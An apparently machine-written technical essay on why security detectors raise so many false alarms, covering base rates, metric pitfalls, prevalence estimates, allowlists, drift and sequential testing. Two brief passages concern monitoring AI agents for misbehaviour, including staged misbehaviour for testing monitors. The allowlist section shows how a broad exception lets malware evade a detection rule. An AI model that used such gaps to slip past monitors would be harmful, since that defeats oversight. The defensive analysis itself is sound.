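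The reviewers found the base-rate fallacy clearly present in only 10% of the papers, but they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers.

An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows that sampling bias can make a detector look better than it is. They trained a detector called DREBIN on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. It caught 96% of the malicious apps. When they used malicious apps from Google Play instead, it caught only 85%. The address play.google.com was one of the features that a detector trained on the mixed-source data relied on most, so that detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. The drop was much less visible in accuracy, which fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

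Even the more realistic version of this test had one malicious app for every ten harmless ones. DREBIN's precision on it was 93%. At the example fleet's base rate, its precision would be about 2.6%.

Many papers summarise a detector with a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, or with the area under that curve. The curve covers false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but in the example fleet the rate must be no higher than 0.02% for half the alarms to be real. The area therefore mostly reflects thresholds that nobody would use. Arp and colleagues compared two detectors of vulnerable code with almost the same area, 0.984 and 0.986. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, one found 82% of the vulnerable code and the other found 96%.

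They recommend looking at ROC curves only up to a false-positive rate that the users could handle, and also using precision-recall curves, which show the precision at each detection rate. The advice about precision-recall curves is good if the test set has a realistic base rate. On a balanced test set, the curve is as misleading as a single precision figure, so the tester should recalculate the precision at each point for a realistic base rate before plotting it.

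Arp and colleagues suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for test sets with too many attacks. The MCC is a score between −1 and 1 that uses all four cells of the table of outcomes, but it also depends on the base rate. The example detector scores 0.94 on the balanced test and 0.13 in the fleet. Publishing the counts in all four cells is more useful, because readers can then calculate both rates, their confidence intervals, and the precision at any base rate.

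### False-positive rates in published work

Erbacher estimated that recent intrusion detectors that don't rely on signatures mostly had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. He thought this was only slightly better than twenty years earlier. As an example, he took a university network that received 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of packets. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the university would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

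No real team would review packets one at a time, and grouping them into connections would make the number far smaller. The review's evidence is also thin. Erbacher said it was not a complete survey, and many of his examples came from the first five pages of Google Scholar results for 2017.

Newer papers report similar rates, although none of them is a survey of the whole field:

- Fernández-Barrios and colleagues went through 21 articles on intrusion detectors that use quantum computing or simulations of it. They could recover false-positive rates together with at least some information about detection from only five. Among the best results was 12 false alarms in 6,000 harmless cases, or 0.2%. In another article, a quantum detector wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless cases and a conventional one 6.9%.
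- *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 2.0% for a new neural network, compared with 5.5% for an older method. On a network with 50,000 connections an hour, the improvement would reduce false alarms from 2,750 an hour to 1,000.
- *HIDBench* (2026) tested language models on the logs of individual computers. The false-positive rate of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 1.4% on one dataset, though it was much lower on another.

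Most of these rates are ten or more times higher than the 1 in 5,300 that the example fleet needs. They are also per connection or event, and a host produces many of those a day.

Erbacher found at least five formulas for "false alarm rate", so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Applied to the example detector, they give 1% (the share of healthy hosts flagged), 98% (the share of alarms that are false), 5% (the share of infected hosts missed), 3% (the average of the first and third) and 6% (their sum). He also found a survey that compared papers' rates in one table although the papers had used different formulas.

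### Infections hidden in "clean" data

To measure a false-positive rate, a tester needs hosts that are known to be clean, but usually has only hosts that nobody has found to be infected. If a share h of these are in fact infected, the measured false-positive rate is

(1 − h)F + hD

which is about F + hD when h is small. For the example detector, this makes little difference. If the operator took the whole fleet to be clean, the measured rate would be 1.02% instead of 1%. But a better detector with a true false-positive rate of 1 in 5,300 would flag about 19 healthy hosts and 19 infected ones, and the operator would count all 38 as false alarms. Its measured rate would be 1 in 2,600, twice the true one. Even a detector that never flagged a healthy host would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,300.

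The remedy is to investigate the apparent false alarms. A better detector leaves fewer of them to check. Arp and colleagues recommend checking these or a random sample of the labels by hand. They also warn against removing uncertain cases from the test data. Those cases are probably the hardest, and removing them makes the detector look better than it is.

García, Grill and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods*, recorded traffic on a university network and labelled it "normal" only if it came from machines they knew and controlled, such as routers and their own laboratory computers. In their first recording, 3.7% of the traffic was labelled normal and 0.9% came from computers they had deliberately infected. They labelled the remaining 95.4% "background" rather than assuming it was clean. Laboratory computers and routers may behave more predictably than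 other people's machines, so a false-positive rate measured on them could be too low.

Labels also distort the detection rate. Operators mostly know about infections that existing tools have caught, and a new detector may well find the same ones easy to catch. Every malicious app in Arp and colleagues' Android experiment had set off at least ten virus scanners, so the result is weak evidence about how well the detector finds malware that most scanners miss.

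### Injected test cases

An operator with too few known infections can create some. García and colleagues ran real malware on virtual computers (simulated machines running on a physical one) connected to the university's network. They made 13 recordings with several kinds of botnet software and up to ten infected machines at a time. They knew which machines they had infected, so they could label that traffic with confidence. They also tested the detectors on botnet families that hadn't been used to develop them, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a family it had seen before.

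Injected cases can test the whole process, including whether the right data reach the detector and whether anyone acts on the alarm. With enough of them, an operator can measure the detection rate fairly precisely for the kinds of infection it injects. But injected cases don't measure how many real infections there are, or how well the detector finds kinds of infection that nobody thought to inject. If the operator injects a hundred easy cases, the confidence interval will be narrow, but the measured detection rate will still be wrong for difficult cases.

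Infections staged for testing may be easier to detect than real ones. Arp and colleagues examined a widely used recording of the Mirai botnet infecting a small network of cameras and other devices. Harmless traffic appeared to stop when the attack started. A simple rule based only on the number of packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Kitsune, an advanced detector built from neural networks, caught 88%. In a real network, Mirai's traffic would probably be a tiny share of the total, and Arp and colleagues did not expect the simple rule to work there.

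A detector can also learn to recognise the way a test case was made. If every infected machine is a virtual machine running the same old version of Windows, the detector might flag that setup rather than the infection. An operator can check for this by adding clean machines set up in exactly the same way and seeing whether the detector flags them too. Similarly, a tester who instructs an AI agent to misbehave has to remove that instruction from the transcript before the monitor reads it.

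### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

Once an operator has measured both error rates, it's tempting to use them to work out how many hosts are infected without investigating any. Let s be the share of the fleet that the detector flags. This consists of infected hosts that it catches and healthy ones that it flags by mistake:

s = πD + (1 − π)F

Multiplying out the brackets gives s = F + π(D − F), and solving for the base rate gives

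π = (s − F) / (D − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, a standard tool in epidemiology since 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way and notes that it fails when D equals F, because the detector then flags the same share of hosts whatever the base rate.

Correcting the flagged share for the detector's error rates works well when the condition is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used this method to estimate how many "skills", add-on packages for AI agents, had security vulnerabilities. The detector flagged 26.1% of them. On a sample checked separately, it had a detection rate of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, which gives a corrected estimate of 26.5%. If the false-positive rate had been one percentage point higher, the estimate would still have been 25.5%.

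In the example fleet, the detector flags 1.0188% of hosts. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 1% leaves 0.0188%, and dividing by 0.94 gives 0.02%, or 20 infected hosts, which is the correct number. But if the operator had measured the false-positive rate as 1.02%, an error of only 0.02 percentage points, the estimate would be slightly below zero. If the operator had measured it as 0.98%, the estimate would be 41 hosts.

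Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the method often gives negative estimates and treats the two error rates as if they were known exactly. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which applies the method to alarms from industrial machinery, sets any negative estimate to zero. This is sensible, but an operator shouldn't take such a zero as evidence that the fleet is clean.

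Measuring the example detector's false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 990,000 clean hosts, ten times the size of the fleet. Even if the rate were known exactly, the number of false alarms would still vary by chance, typically by about 31 either way if they are independent, and there are only 19 real alarms. An estimate of the number of infected hosts could easily come out anywhere from below zero to more than 80.

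The image-sharing company Pinterest faces a similar problem in measuring the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured share. In the example fleet, the false-positive rate is 98% of the measured share. At that level the correction is essential, but the corrected figure is far too imprecise to use.

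They also measure the error rates on a sample drawn the same way as the main one, because a rate from an easier set of cases could be badly wrong. For example, the reviewers in *From Alarms to Probabilities* had a false-positive rate of 58% on a deliberately difficult set of machine sounds, whereas the analysis assumed 5% to 10% for the easier ones.

The formula cannot give a useful estimate of the failure rate when a detector raises no alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI model that checked the conversations of other AI agents and flagged none in one batch, and concludes that this result was uninformative about the true failure rate. That is right if nobody knows what share of failures the checker can catch. If it is known to catch at least a fifth of them, then by the rule of three, no flags in n independent conversations means that the failure rate is probably below 15/n.

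Investigating the alarms gives a much better estimate of the number of infected hosts than subtracting the expected number of false alarms. If the operator of the example fleet checks all 1,019 flagged hosts and confirms 19 infections, dividing 19 by the 95% detection rate gives an estimate of 20. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-positive rate, and it stays between 19 and 25 even if the detection rate is known only to be between 75% and 99.9%.

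This still depends on a detection rate that may not apply to unfamiliar infections, so the operator should also check some of the hosts that the detector passed. A random sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including the one missed host. If the operator found no infections in the sample, they could conclude only that probably fewer than about 300 of the 98,981 passed hosts are infected. The operator can learn more from the same amount of work by checking the more suspicious hosts more often and weighting the results to compensate (importance sampling).

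## Healthy machines that behave abnormally

Some false alarms happen by chance, and the host would probably pass a second test. Others come from healthy hosts that behave unusually, and testing these again often produces the same alarm. This kind of false alarm, called benign abnormality, caused about half the alerts at the supercomputing centre.

### What an anomaly detector measures

An anomaly detector measures only how rare a behaviour is among healthy hosts, which is the denominator of a likelihood ratio. Suppose 1 in 1,000 healthy hosts contacts a country it has never contacted before on any given day. If half of all infected hosts do the same, the ratio is 500 and the behaviour is strong evidence of infection. If infected hosts do it as often as healthy ones, the ratio is 1 and the behaviour is not evidence of infection. The detector gives the same score in both cases because it has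 learned only from healthy hosts.

Axelsson noted that some anomaly detectors look for intrusions indirectly, by checking whether the person using an account behaves like its usual user. A difference may mean that someone has stolen the account, but it could also mean that the user has a new job.

Many anomaly detectors flag a fixed share of healthy activity by design. *Improving Router Security using BERT* (2026) sets the threshold of its home-router detector at a chosen percentile of the scores of harmless traffic. This lets the operator choose the false-positive rate, but a threshold at the 99th percentile will flag about 1% of harmless traffic even if no router is infected.

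*CADeSH* (Meidan, Avraham and colleagues, 2023) sorts the traffic of smart-home devices into three classes instead of two: frequent, "rare yet benign", and unknown. Traffic from a webcam restarting or zooming in is classed as rare yet benign, and only unknown traffic raises an alarm.

### Common causes

Each common cause of benign abnormality looks like some kind of attack or fault:

| Cause | What the detector sees | What it resembles |
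|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | A camera downloads a large file, restarts and contacts new servers | Malware installing itself and contacting its operator |
| Backup | A program reads a whole disk directly | A thief copying the disk |
| Administrator's scanner | One machine tries to connect to thousands of others | An infected machine looking for victims |
| New workload | A deployment tool runs encoded commands on many servers | An intruder hiding commands |
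| Flash crowd | Thousands of new visitors request the same page within minutes | A denial-of-service attack |
| Ageing hardware | A disk repeats more and more failed reads, and its server slows down | A hidden program using up the server's capacity |
| Changed habits | A motion detector sends more alerts because the family is home for the holidays | A hijacked device sending extra traffic |

The backup and deployment examples come from *The Exclusion Ratchet*, and the motion detector from Meidan and colleagues.

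Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on company computers. The detectors record which programs, files and network addresses interact on a computer, learn the normal pattern and flag departures from it. One test machine was free of attacks, but new file names, commands and addresses appeared on it every day. After training on one day of its activity, three detectors had false-positive rates above 23% over the following week. A fourth stayed below 12%. The fifth stayed below 1%, but it caught only 1 of 44 malicious items in a separate staged attack.

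About half the false alarms from two of the detectors came from activity that was rare in the training data. For example, one Windows process ran more than 2,000 scripts that collected hardware information. Other false alarms came from completely new activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. Changed names and addresses caused most of the false alarms from one detector.

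Standard test data are much less varied than data from real computers. In one widely used dataset, over 96% of processes had fewer than 20% unfamiliar log records. On a real computer, only about 65% of processes did, and about 20% of processes had only unfamiliar records.

A short test can also miss these causes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a detector that automatically cuts suspicious devices off the network. It raised 4 false alarms in 137 one-minute windows, a false-positive rate of 2.92%. At that rate, it would raise about 42 a day. The long-run rate could well be higher, because 137 minutes of ordinary operation is unlikely to include a firmware update, a weekly backup or a holiday.

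### Harmless commands that look like attacks

Attackers often use programs that are already on a computer and that security software can't simply block. For example, the Windows program certutil manages security certificates but can also download files. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for the misuse of 16 such programs. Unlike a pure anomaly detector, it was trained on published examples of attacks as well as harmless commands recorded on client machines.

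The detector averaged 99.4% accuracy in testing. In a further trial, it flagged all 83 malicious commands, though some of these were also in its training data. Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, caught eight of the 83. Stamp then ran the detector on a live stream of commands from many client machines, where the detector raised far more false alarms than expected.

Stamp attributes this to the base-rate fallacy, which must be a large part of the explanation. The published scores imply that about half the test cases were malicious, whereas almost all live commands are harmless. The scores also imply a false-positive rate of about 1.2% for msiexec, which installs software. If an administrator used it to install a program on 10,000 machines, there would be about 120 false alarms at that rate, or possibly 10,000 if every machine ran the same command and it happened to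 look suspicious.

The detector also scores each word of a command and uses the highest score, so a long harmless command has more chances to trigger an alarm. Stamp doesn't give the number of live false alarms, so readers can't separate the effect of the base rate from the effect of harmless commands unlike those in the test. The paper recommends filtering the alarms, for example with a list of permitted commands, and keeping human analysts.

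### Persistent and random false alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to repeat the test and act only on hosts that fail every time. This works less well if the same healthy hosts keep failing.

Suppose that 1% of the healthy hosts in the example fleet are persistently odd and set off the detector at every test. The detector flags each of the other healthy hosts at random, one time in 1,000. The expected numbers of false alarms are then:

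| Consecutive alarms required | Odd hosts flagged | Other healthy hosts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99 | 1.10% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.00% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1.00% |

Requiring three alarms removes practically all the random false alarms and leaves about 1,000 odd hosts. More generally, if a share *o* of healthy hosts is persistently odd and the detector flags the rest at random with probability *r*, requiring *k* alarms in a row gives a false-positive rate of

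o + (1 − o)r<sup>k</sup>

The second term quickly approaches zero, but the first doesn't change. Repeating the same test can therefore lower the false-positive rate only to the share of persistently odd hosts.

An operator who knew only that the first test had a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and assumed that its errors were independent, would expect 0.13 healthy machines to fail all three tests. The real number would be about 1,000. If the detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each infected host on each test, about 17 of the 20 infected hosts will fail all three, and precision will be 1.7%, the same as after one test.

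The operator can discover this by running the test twice. If errors were independent, only about 12 of the 1,099 healthy hosts flagged the first time would be flagged again. If about 1,000 are, most of the false alarms are persistent. For half the remaining alarms to be real, the operator would have to clear about 98% of the odd hosts some other way, perhaps with an independent kind of test.

Smoothing a detector's score over time has the same limitation. According to *Improving Router Security using BERT*, smoothing dampens the brief, harmless spikes common in home networks but still lets the detector react to lasting changes. A firmware update can also cause a lasting change, so the detector may still flag a healthy machine.

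### A baseline for each device

Some hosts look odd only because the detector compares them with machines of a different kind. A baby monitor that streams sound all night, as it always has, looks unusual among thermostats. Learning a separate baseline for each device fixes this.

In *N-BaIoT*, Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018) did this for nine devices, including doorbells, security cameras, a thermostat and a baby monitor. They recorded each device's traffic right after installation, when it was most likely to be clean. Each time a packet arrived, their system summarized recent traffic in 115 numbers. These were 23 statistics, such as the number and average size of packets, each computed over five periods from a tenth of a second to a minute.

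Each device had its own autoencoder, a neural network that compressed the 115 numbers in a snapshot to about a quarter as many and then reconstructed them. Because it was trained only on that device's normal traffic, it reconstructed familiar snapshots well and unfamiliar ones badly. The system treated a snapshot as anomalous if its reconstruction error was more than one standard deviation above the average for normal traffic.

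Single snapshots gave false alarms about 5–7% of the time, so the researchers took a majority vote over a run of consecutive snapshots. For each device, they chose the shortest run that produced no false alarms on a separate set of normal traffic. These runs ranged from 20 to 82 snapshots. They then infected the devices with two well-known botnet programs, Mirai and BASHLITE, and launched attacks from them. The system detected every attack, in 174 milliseconds on average, with a mean false-positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 2.6% to 8.6% for three standard anomaly detectors.

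The vote helped much less than it would have with independent errors. Even with a 7% error rate per snapshot, a majority of 20 independent snapshots would be wrong less than once in 50 million votes. Some clustering of errors was inevitable because consecutive snapshots cover overlapping periods. But the false alarms were also concentrated in particular devices. Most devices had none, so the others must have averaged a false-alarm rate of roughly 1.5% or more.

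The baby monitor had the worst results, even though it supplied the most training data. It had an intercom, motion and sound detection, and sensors for light, temperature and humidity, so its normal behaviour was harder to learn. Across the four detectors in the study, devices with more variable incoming traffic tended to have more false alarms. Meidan and colleagues suggest that organisations could refuse to connect devices whose behaviour is too unpredictable.

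A baseline for each device can fail if the device is already infected when the detector starts learning. Xiao and colleagues found a real case in which an attacker had begun stealing information from a computer before anyone installed a detector. When they trained their five detectors on that computer's records, four each caught at most a quarter of the malicious items. The fifth still caught 95%, because the attack was rare even in the training data, but it also flagged 13% of the harmless items.

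Separate baselines also take a lot of work to maintain. The company in that study had more than 5,000 office computers and 10,000 cloud servers, and the researchers considered a detector for each one impractical. Reusing a baseline from another machine can cause many false positives. A detector they trained on a real user's computer had a false-positive rate of 83% on a nearly new one, compared with 5% when trained on the new machine's own activity.

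### Comparison with similar devices

An operator can instead compare each device with others of the same model that do the same job. A single camera contacting a new server is suspicious, but if every camera of that model does so on the same day, the manufacturer has probably changed something. A system called Minder compares the servers in an AI training job in a similar way.

Meidan and colleagues tested this approach in CADeSH with eight identical Amazon Fire TV streaming devices. Seven were in five homes and supplied the training data. The eighth was in a laboratory, where the researchers ran cryptocurrency-mining software on it and scanned it as some botnets do. Among other things, the system counted how often the other devices had contacted the same network and port during the previous hour.

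A first stage used an autoencoder to pick out infrequent traffic. It flagged 10,489 of the laboratory device's 22,472 harmless connections, or 47%. A second stage compared these with 15 groups of rare but harmless connections from the homes and cleared all but 315, giving a final false-positive rate of 1.4%. The system caught all 1,703 mining connections and 98% of the 3,080 scanning connections.

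This result is probably too high, because the researchers used the test data to choose the system's settings. The chosen settings scored 0.84 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, but the average over all the settings they tried was 0.29.

Updates can cause false alarms in peer comparison. Manufacturers often send an update to a small share of devices first. If it reaches 1% of the example fleet, about 1,000 healthy hosts suddenly differ from their peers. Once nearly all the hosts have it, the few that haven't updated look odd instead. An update that reaches every host at once causes no difference between peers, so the comparison can't show whether it is faulty or malicious.

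A widespread infection can also make infected devices look normal. In CADeSH, a connection to a new address looks less suspicious if other devices of the same model have recently contacted that address. This makes sense when the address is a manufacturer's new server, but it also makes a botnet's control server look less suspicious. If each host in the example fleet has 99 peers and the 20 infections are scattered at random, an infected host has only about a 2% chance of having an infected peer. But botnets often exploit a flaw in a particular model, as with the Edimax camera. If all 20 infections are in one group of 100 hosts, each infected host has 19 infected peers.

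An operator therefore also needs to watch for changes that affect a whole group. Meidan and colleagues suggest that many strong anomalies in many homes at once could be a sign of a spreading attack, but they left this for later work.

### Update and maintenance records

Records of planned work can explain why many hosts behave abnormally. A detector given the backup schedule can be set to treat heavy disk activity at two in the morning as normal, and a ticket for a failing disk can explain why a server has slowed down.

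*IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a system that checks for new firmware from the manufacturer when a home device's behaviour changes. If there is new firmware, the system treats the change as an update and relearns the device's normal behaviour. If not, a person examines the device and either disables it or lets the system relearn.

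A release date is weak evidence that an update caused a change, because it shows only that an update was possible. Suppose a manufacturer releases firmware every 30 days, and the system accepts any change in the week after each release. If infections happen at random times, about 23% of them will fall in that week, and the system will learn the infected behaviour as normal. An attacker who knows the release dates can wait for one. It would be safer for the system to accept only the changes that an update should cause. New firmware may explain a restart and a connection to a new server belonging to the manufacturer, but it doesn't explain why a camera is scanning its neighbours. Records can also be incomplete, especially when an administrator makes an urgent repair.

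### Allowlists

If a harmless activity keeps causing alarms, an analyst can, with little effort, add it to an allowlist so that the detector ignores it.

An exception can easily cover more than the behavior it was written for. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes a rule that raised an alarm when an account deleted or disabled important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those for system recovery, disk encryption and Defender. Upgrades to Defender delete and recreate its tasks, so they kept setting off the rule. The rule's maintainers made it ignore all accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which belong to machines rather than people. This stopped the false alarms, but it also lets malware acting through a machine account delete the recovery tasks without setting off the rule.

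The paper examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. They lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against an attack technique. Of the exceptions based on a file's name or location, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% just by choosing the right file name.

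SigmaHQ serves many organisations, so these figures may not match a company's private rules. But many companies use its rules and inherit exceptions for software they may never have run. An operator can reduce the risk by giving every exception a recorded reason and an expiry date, and by tying it to something an attacker can't easily copy, such as a folder that only administrators can write to.

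Xiao and colleagues tried automating this step. They grouped flagged processes with similar activity and treated the frequent ones as harmless, which cut one detector's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. But this is risky because attacks can be repetitive too. In a cryptocurrency-mining attack they studied, the same detector's 27,329 correctly flagged items came from only 112 distinct programs, files and addresses.

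### Relearning what is normal

All these baselines go out of date. This is called drift, and it can affect some types of device more than others. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, trained a model to identify 21 types of connected device from their traffic. They used three months of data from late 2021 and then ran the model unchanged for two years. It continued to recognise six types well but got worse at eleven. Its performance on the other four fell and later recovered.

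They also built a detector for changes in behaviour. During the first six months, it flagged an average of 29% of the traffic that the model still identified correctly, and this share grew later. Drift was one cause. Another was that the detector checked 22 measurements and flagged a connection if any one of them was outside its normal range. Each range excluded about 1% of normal values, so if the measurements were independent, about 20% of unchanged traffic would fail at least one check. Adding measurements to an anomaly detector therefore makes it more likely to flag healthy hosts.

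Retraining the model every week almost completely restored its performance, but required about 33,000 correctly labelled connections a week. When fewer connections could be labelled, choosing them at random worked better than choosing those the change detector had flagged, because the flagged ones represented only some of the new behaviour.

In *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift*, Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda (2025) found an even larger benefit from relearning. They ran detectors on traffic in which the type of attack changed three times. A fixed detector averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.64, while one that kept learning averaged 0.99. But the adaptive detector received the correct label for every connection immediately after classifying it, and nobody can supply those labels in a real fleet. The experiment mainly tested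 changes in attacks rather than changes in healthy behaviour.

A detector that keeps retraining on unlabeled data will eventually classify any persistent behavior as normal. *Diffusion-Induced Spatial Attention Overlapping Community Detection* (2026) notes that a detector can catch the start of an attack quickly and then stop raising alarms because "the anomaly phase becomes the new normal". An alarm that stops by itself is therefore not evidence that the host has recovered.

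A slow infection may never cause an alarm. Suppose a detector tracks how much data a host sends. Each day it moves its baseline a tenth of the way towards that day's traffic, and it raises an alarm if traffic is more than 50% above the baseline. If an infection suddenly doubles the traffic, the detector raises alarms for four days, until the baseline has risen enough to stop them. If the infection instead increases traffic by 4% a day, traffic never gets more than 40% above the baseline, so the detector raises no alarm even though the host is sending ten times as much data after 59 days.

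If traffic grows by a fraction *g* each day and the baseline moves a fraction *a* of the way towards it, the gap between them approaches *g*/*a* of the baseline, so slower relearning makes gradual infections easier to catch. If the baseline moved only 1% of the way each day, 4% daily growth would trigger an alarm within two weeks. But a harmless firmware update that doubled a host's traffic would then trigger alarms for 41 days instead of four.

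An operator can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping an old baseline and comparing each host with it every few months. The comparison will reveal slow growth that the current baseline now includes. It will also flag many healthy hosts that have changed, so someone has to find out why a host changed before replacing its old baseline.

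## Combining repeated, staged and pooled tests

After one alarm from the example detector, the odds that a host is infected are 95 to 4,999, a chance of about 2%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the host, the odds increase 95-fold again and become 9,025 to 4,999, a 64% chance. A third such alarm would raise the chance to 99.4%.

### When the odds multiply

An operator who acts only on hosts that both tests flag will act on about 18 infected hosts and 10 healthy ones. The detection rate falls to 90%, because the second test catches only 95% of the 95% that the first one caught. Acting on hosts that either test flags catches 99.75% of infected hosts but produces about 2,000 false alarms.

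A clean result also multiplies the odds of infection by (1 − D)/(1 − F), here about 1/20, so a host that one test flags and the other passes has only a 0.1% chance of being infected.

All this assumes that the tests are independent among healthy hosts and, separately, among infected ones. A healthy host that set off the first test must be no more likely than other healthy hosts to set off the second. Persistently odd machines break this condition. Suppose the second test flags 1% of healthy hosts overall but 20% of the healthy ones that the first test flagged. For hosts that the first test flagged, a second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and raises the chance of infection to only 8%. An operator can measure that 20% by running the second test on hosts whose first alarms investigators have found to be false. This rate will probably be lower if the tests use different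 evidence, such as network traffic and the files on the disk.

Correlation between the two tests' results on infected hosts does less harm when a rule requires both alarms. If the tests tend to catch the same infections, the rule misses fewer than 10% of infected hosts. But the tests then also tend to miss the same infections, so using the second to look for infections the first missed will find few more.

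### Counting suspicious signs

Many detectors count the suspicious signs a machine shows and flag it when the count reaches a threshold. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) calculated how often such a rule flags innocent people. In his main example, a system checks for 1,000 signs and flags anyone who shows at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing each sign, and so shows five on average. About 0.0226% of innocent people reach 15, which is 226 in a city of a million. The chance of showing 15 particular signs is far smaller, about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but the system flags people for any 15 of the 1,000.

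Whether this is a failure, as Pollanen treats it, depends on the base rate. In the example fleet, the same rule would raise about 23 false alarms. If most of the 20 infected hosts showed at least 15 signs, nearly half the alarms would be real, compared with 2% for the example detector.

Small changes can ruin such a rule. If the operator starts watching for another 500 signs and leaves the threshold at 15, about 1% of healthy hosts will reach it, 45 times as many as before. Correlation between signs has an even larger effect. Suppose the 1,000 signs form 100 groups of ten that always appear together, perhaps because one program triggers all ten. A healthy host still shows five signs on average, but about 9% of healthy hosts will show at least two groups, and therefore at least 20 signs.

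Differences between hosts also affect the number of false alerts. Pollanen compares two districts with 100,000 innocent residents each, where a person is flagged for matching at least three of 100 signs. Residents of the more heavily watched district are four times as likely to match each sign, and they receive 23 times as many false alerts (32,300 compared with 1,400). Busy servers in a fleet would presumably also receive more false alerts. Pollanen's results come from a mathematical model, which Pollanen did not test on data from a working surveillance system.

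Counting signs also gives each one the same weight. Adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios is better, because strong signs then raise a host's total more and normal behaviour lowers it. The sum still overstates the evidence when the signs are correlated.

### A cheap screen and a confirmation test

The second test can be much more thorough if it runs only on the hosts that a cheap first screen has flagged.

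Suppose the confirmation test is a memory scan that takes 20 minutes, catches 90% of infected hosts and flags 1 in 1,000 healthy ones. Scanning the whole fleet would take about 33,000 hours of machine time. Scanning only the 1,019 hosts that the example detector flags would take 340 hours and give a much cleaner result:

| Search | Hosts scanned | Infected hosts found | False alarms | Precision |
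|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0 | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Memory scan of every host | 100,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Screen, then scan | 1,019 | 17.1 | 1 | 94% |
| Looser screen, then scan | 5,019 | 17.8 | 5 | 78% |

If the stages are independent, their false-positive rates multiply, so few false alarms remain. Their detection rates multiply too, because a later stage cannot recover an infected host that an earlier one discarded. Five stages that each keep 95% of infected hosts together keep only 77%.

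The first stage should therefore usually have a high detection rate, even if it also flags many healthy hosts. The looser screen in the last row catches 99% of infected hosts and flags 5% of healthy ones. It finds 0.7 more infected hosts on average but requires 4,000 more scans, which would take about 1,300 hours. Whether the extra scans are worthwhile depends on how much harm an infected host does.

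Multiplying the detection rates measured separately for each stage can give the wrong overall rate, because the stages may not be independent. Injecting test cases at the start of the process avoids this problem.

### Wald's sequential test

The number of tests can also vary from host to host. Some hosts look healthy after a few observations, while others need many more. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a method that continues only until the evidence is strong enough in one direction:

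1. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α and an acceptable miss rate β. Set an upper threshold A = (1 − β)/α and a lower threshold B = β/(1 − α).
2. Start the host with a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. After each observation, multiply the ratio by the likelihood ratio of that observation.
4. Flag the host if the ratio reaches A, and clear it if the ratio falls to B. Otherwise, take another observation.

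Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, if the tester knows how healthy and infected hosts behave, no test with error rates as low as these needs fewer observations on average for either kind of host.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used the method to catch computers that scan a network for vulnerable servers. A scanner has no list of the addresses in use, so many of its connection attempts fail. On records from two sites, the method needed only four or five connection attempts to detect a scanner.

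Suppose that 20% of a healthy host's attempts to reach new addresses fail, compared with 80% of a scanning host's. Each failure then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. For the example fleet, let the false-alarm rate α be 1 in 5,300, at which half the alarms are real, and let the miss rate β be 5%. The upper threshold is then about 5,000 and the lower one is 0.05. The test flags a host once its failures outnumber its successes by seven and clears it once its successes outnumber its failures by three.

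This test would catch 98% of scanning hosts and flag about 1 in 17,000 healthy ones. It does better than the chosen rates because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots the thresholds. A decision takes five attempts on average for a healthy host and eleven for a scanning one. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 21 from every host to do as well.

However, these error rates apply to each decision. If the test restarts each time it clears a host, and each host tries 100 new addresses a day, the test will make about 20 decisions per host per day. The fleet will then produce about 120 false alarms a day instead of six.

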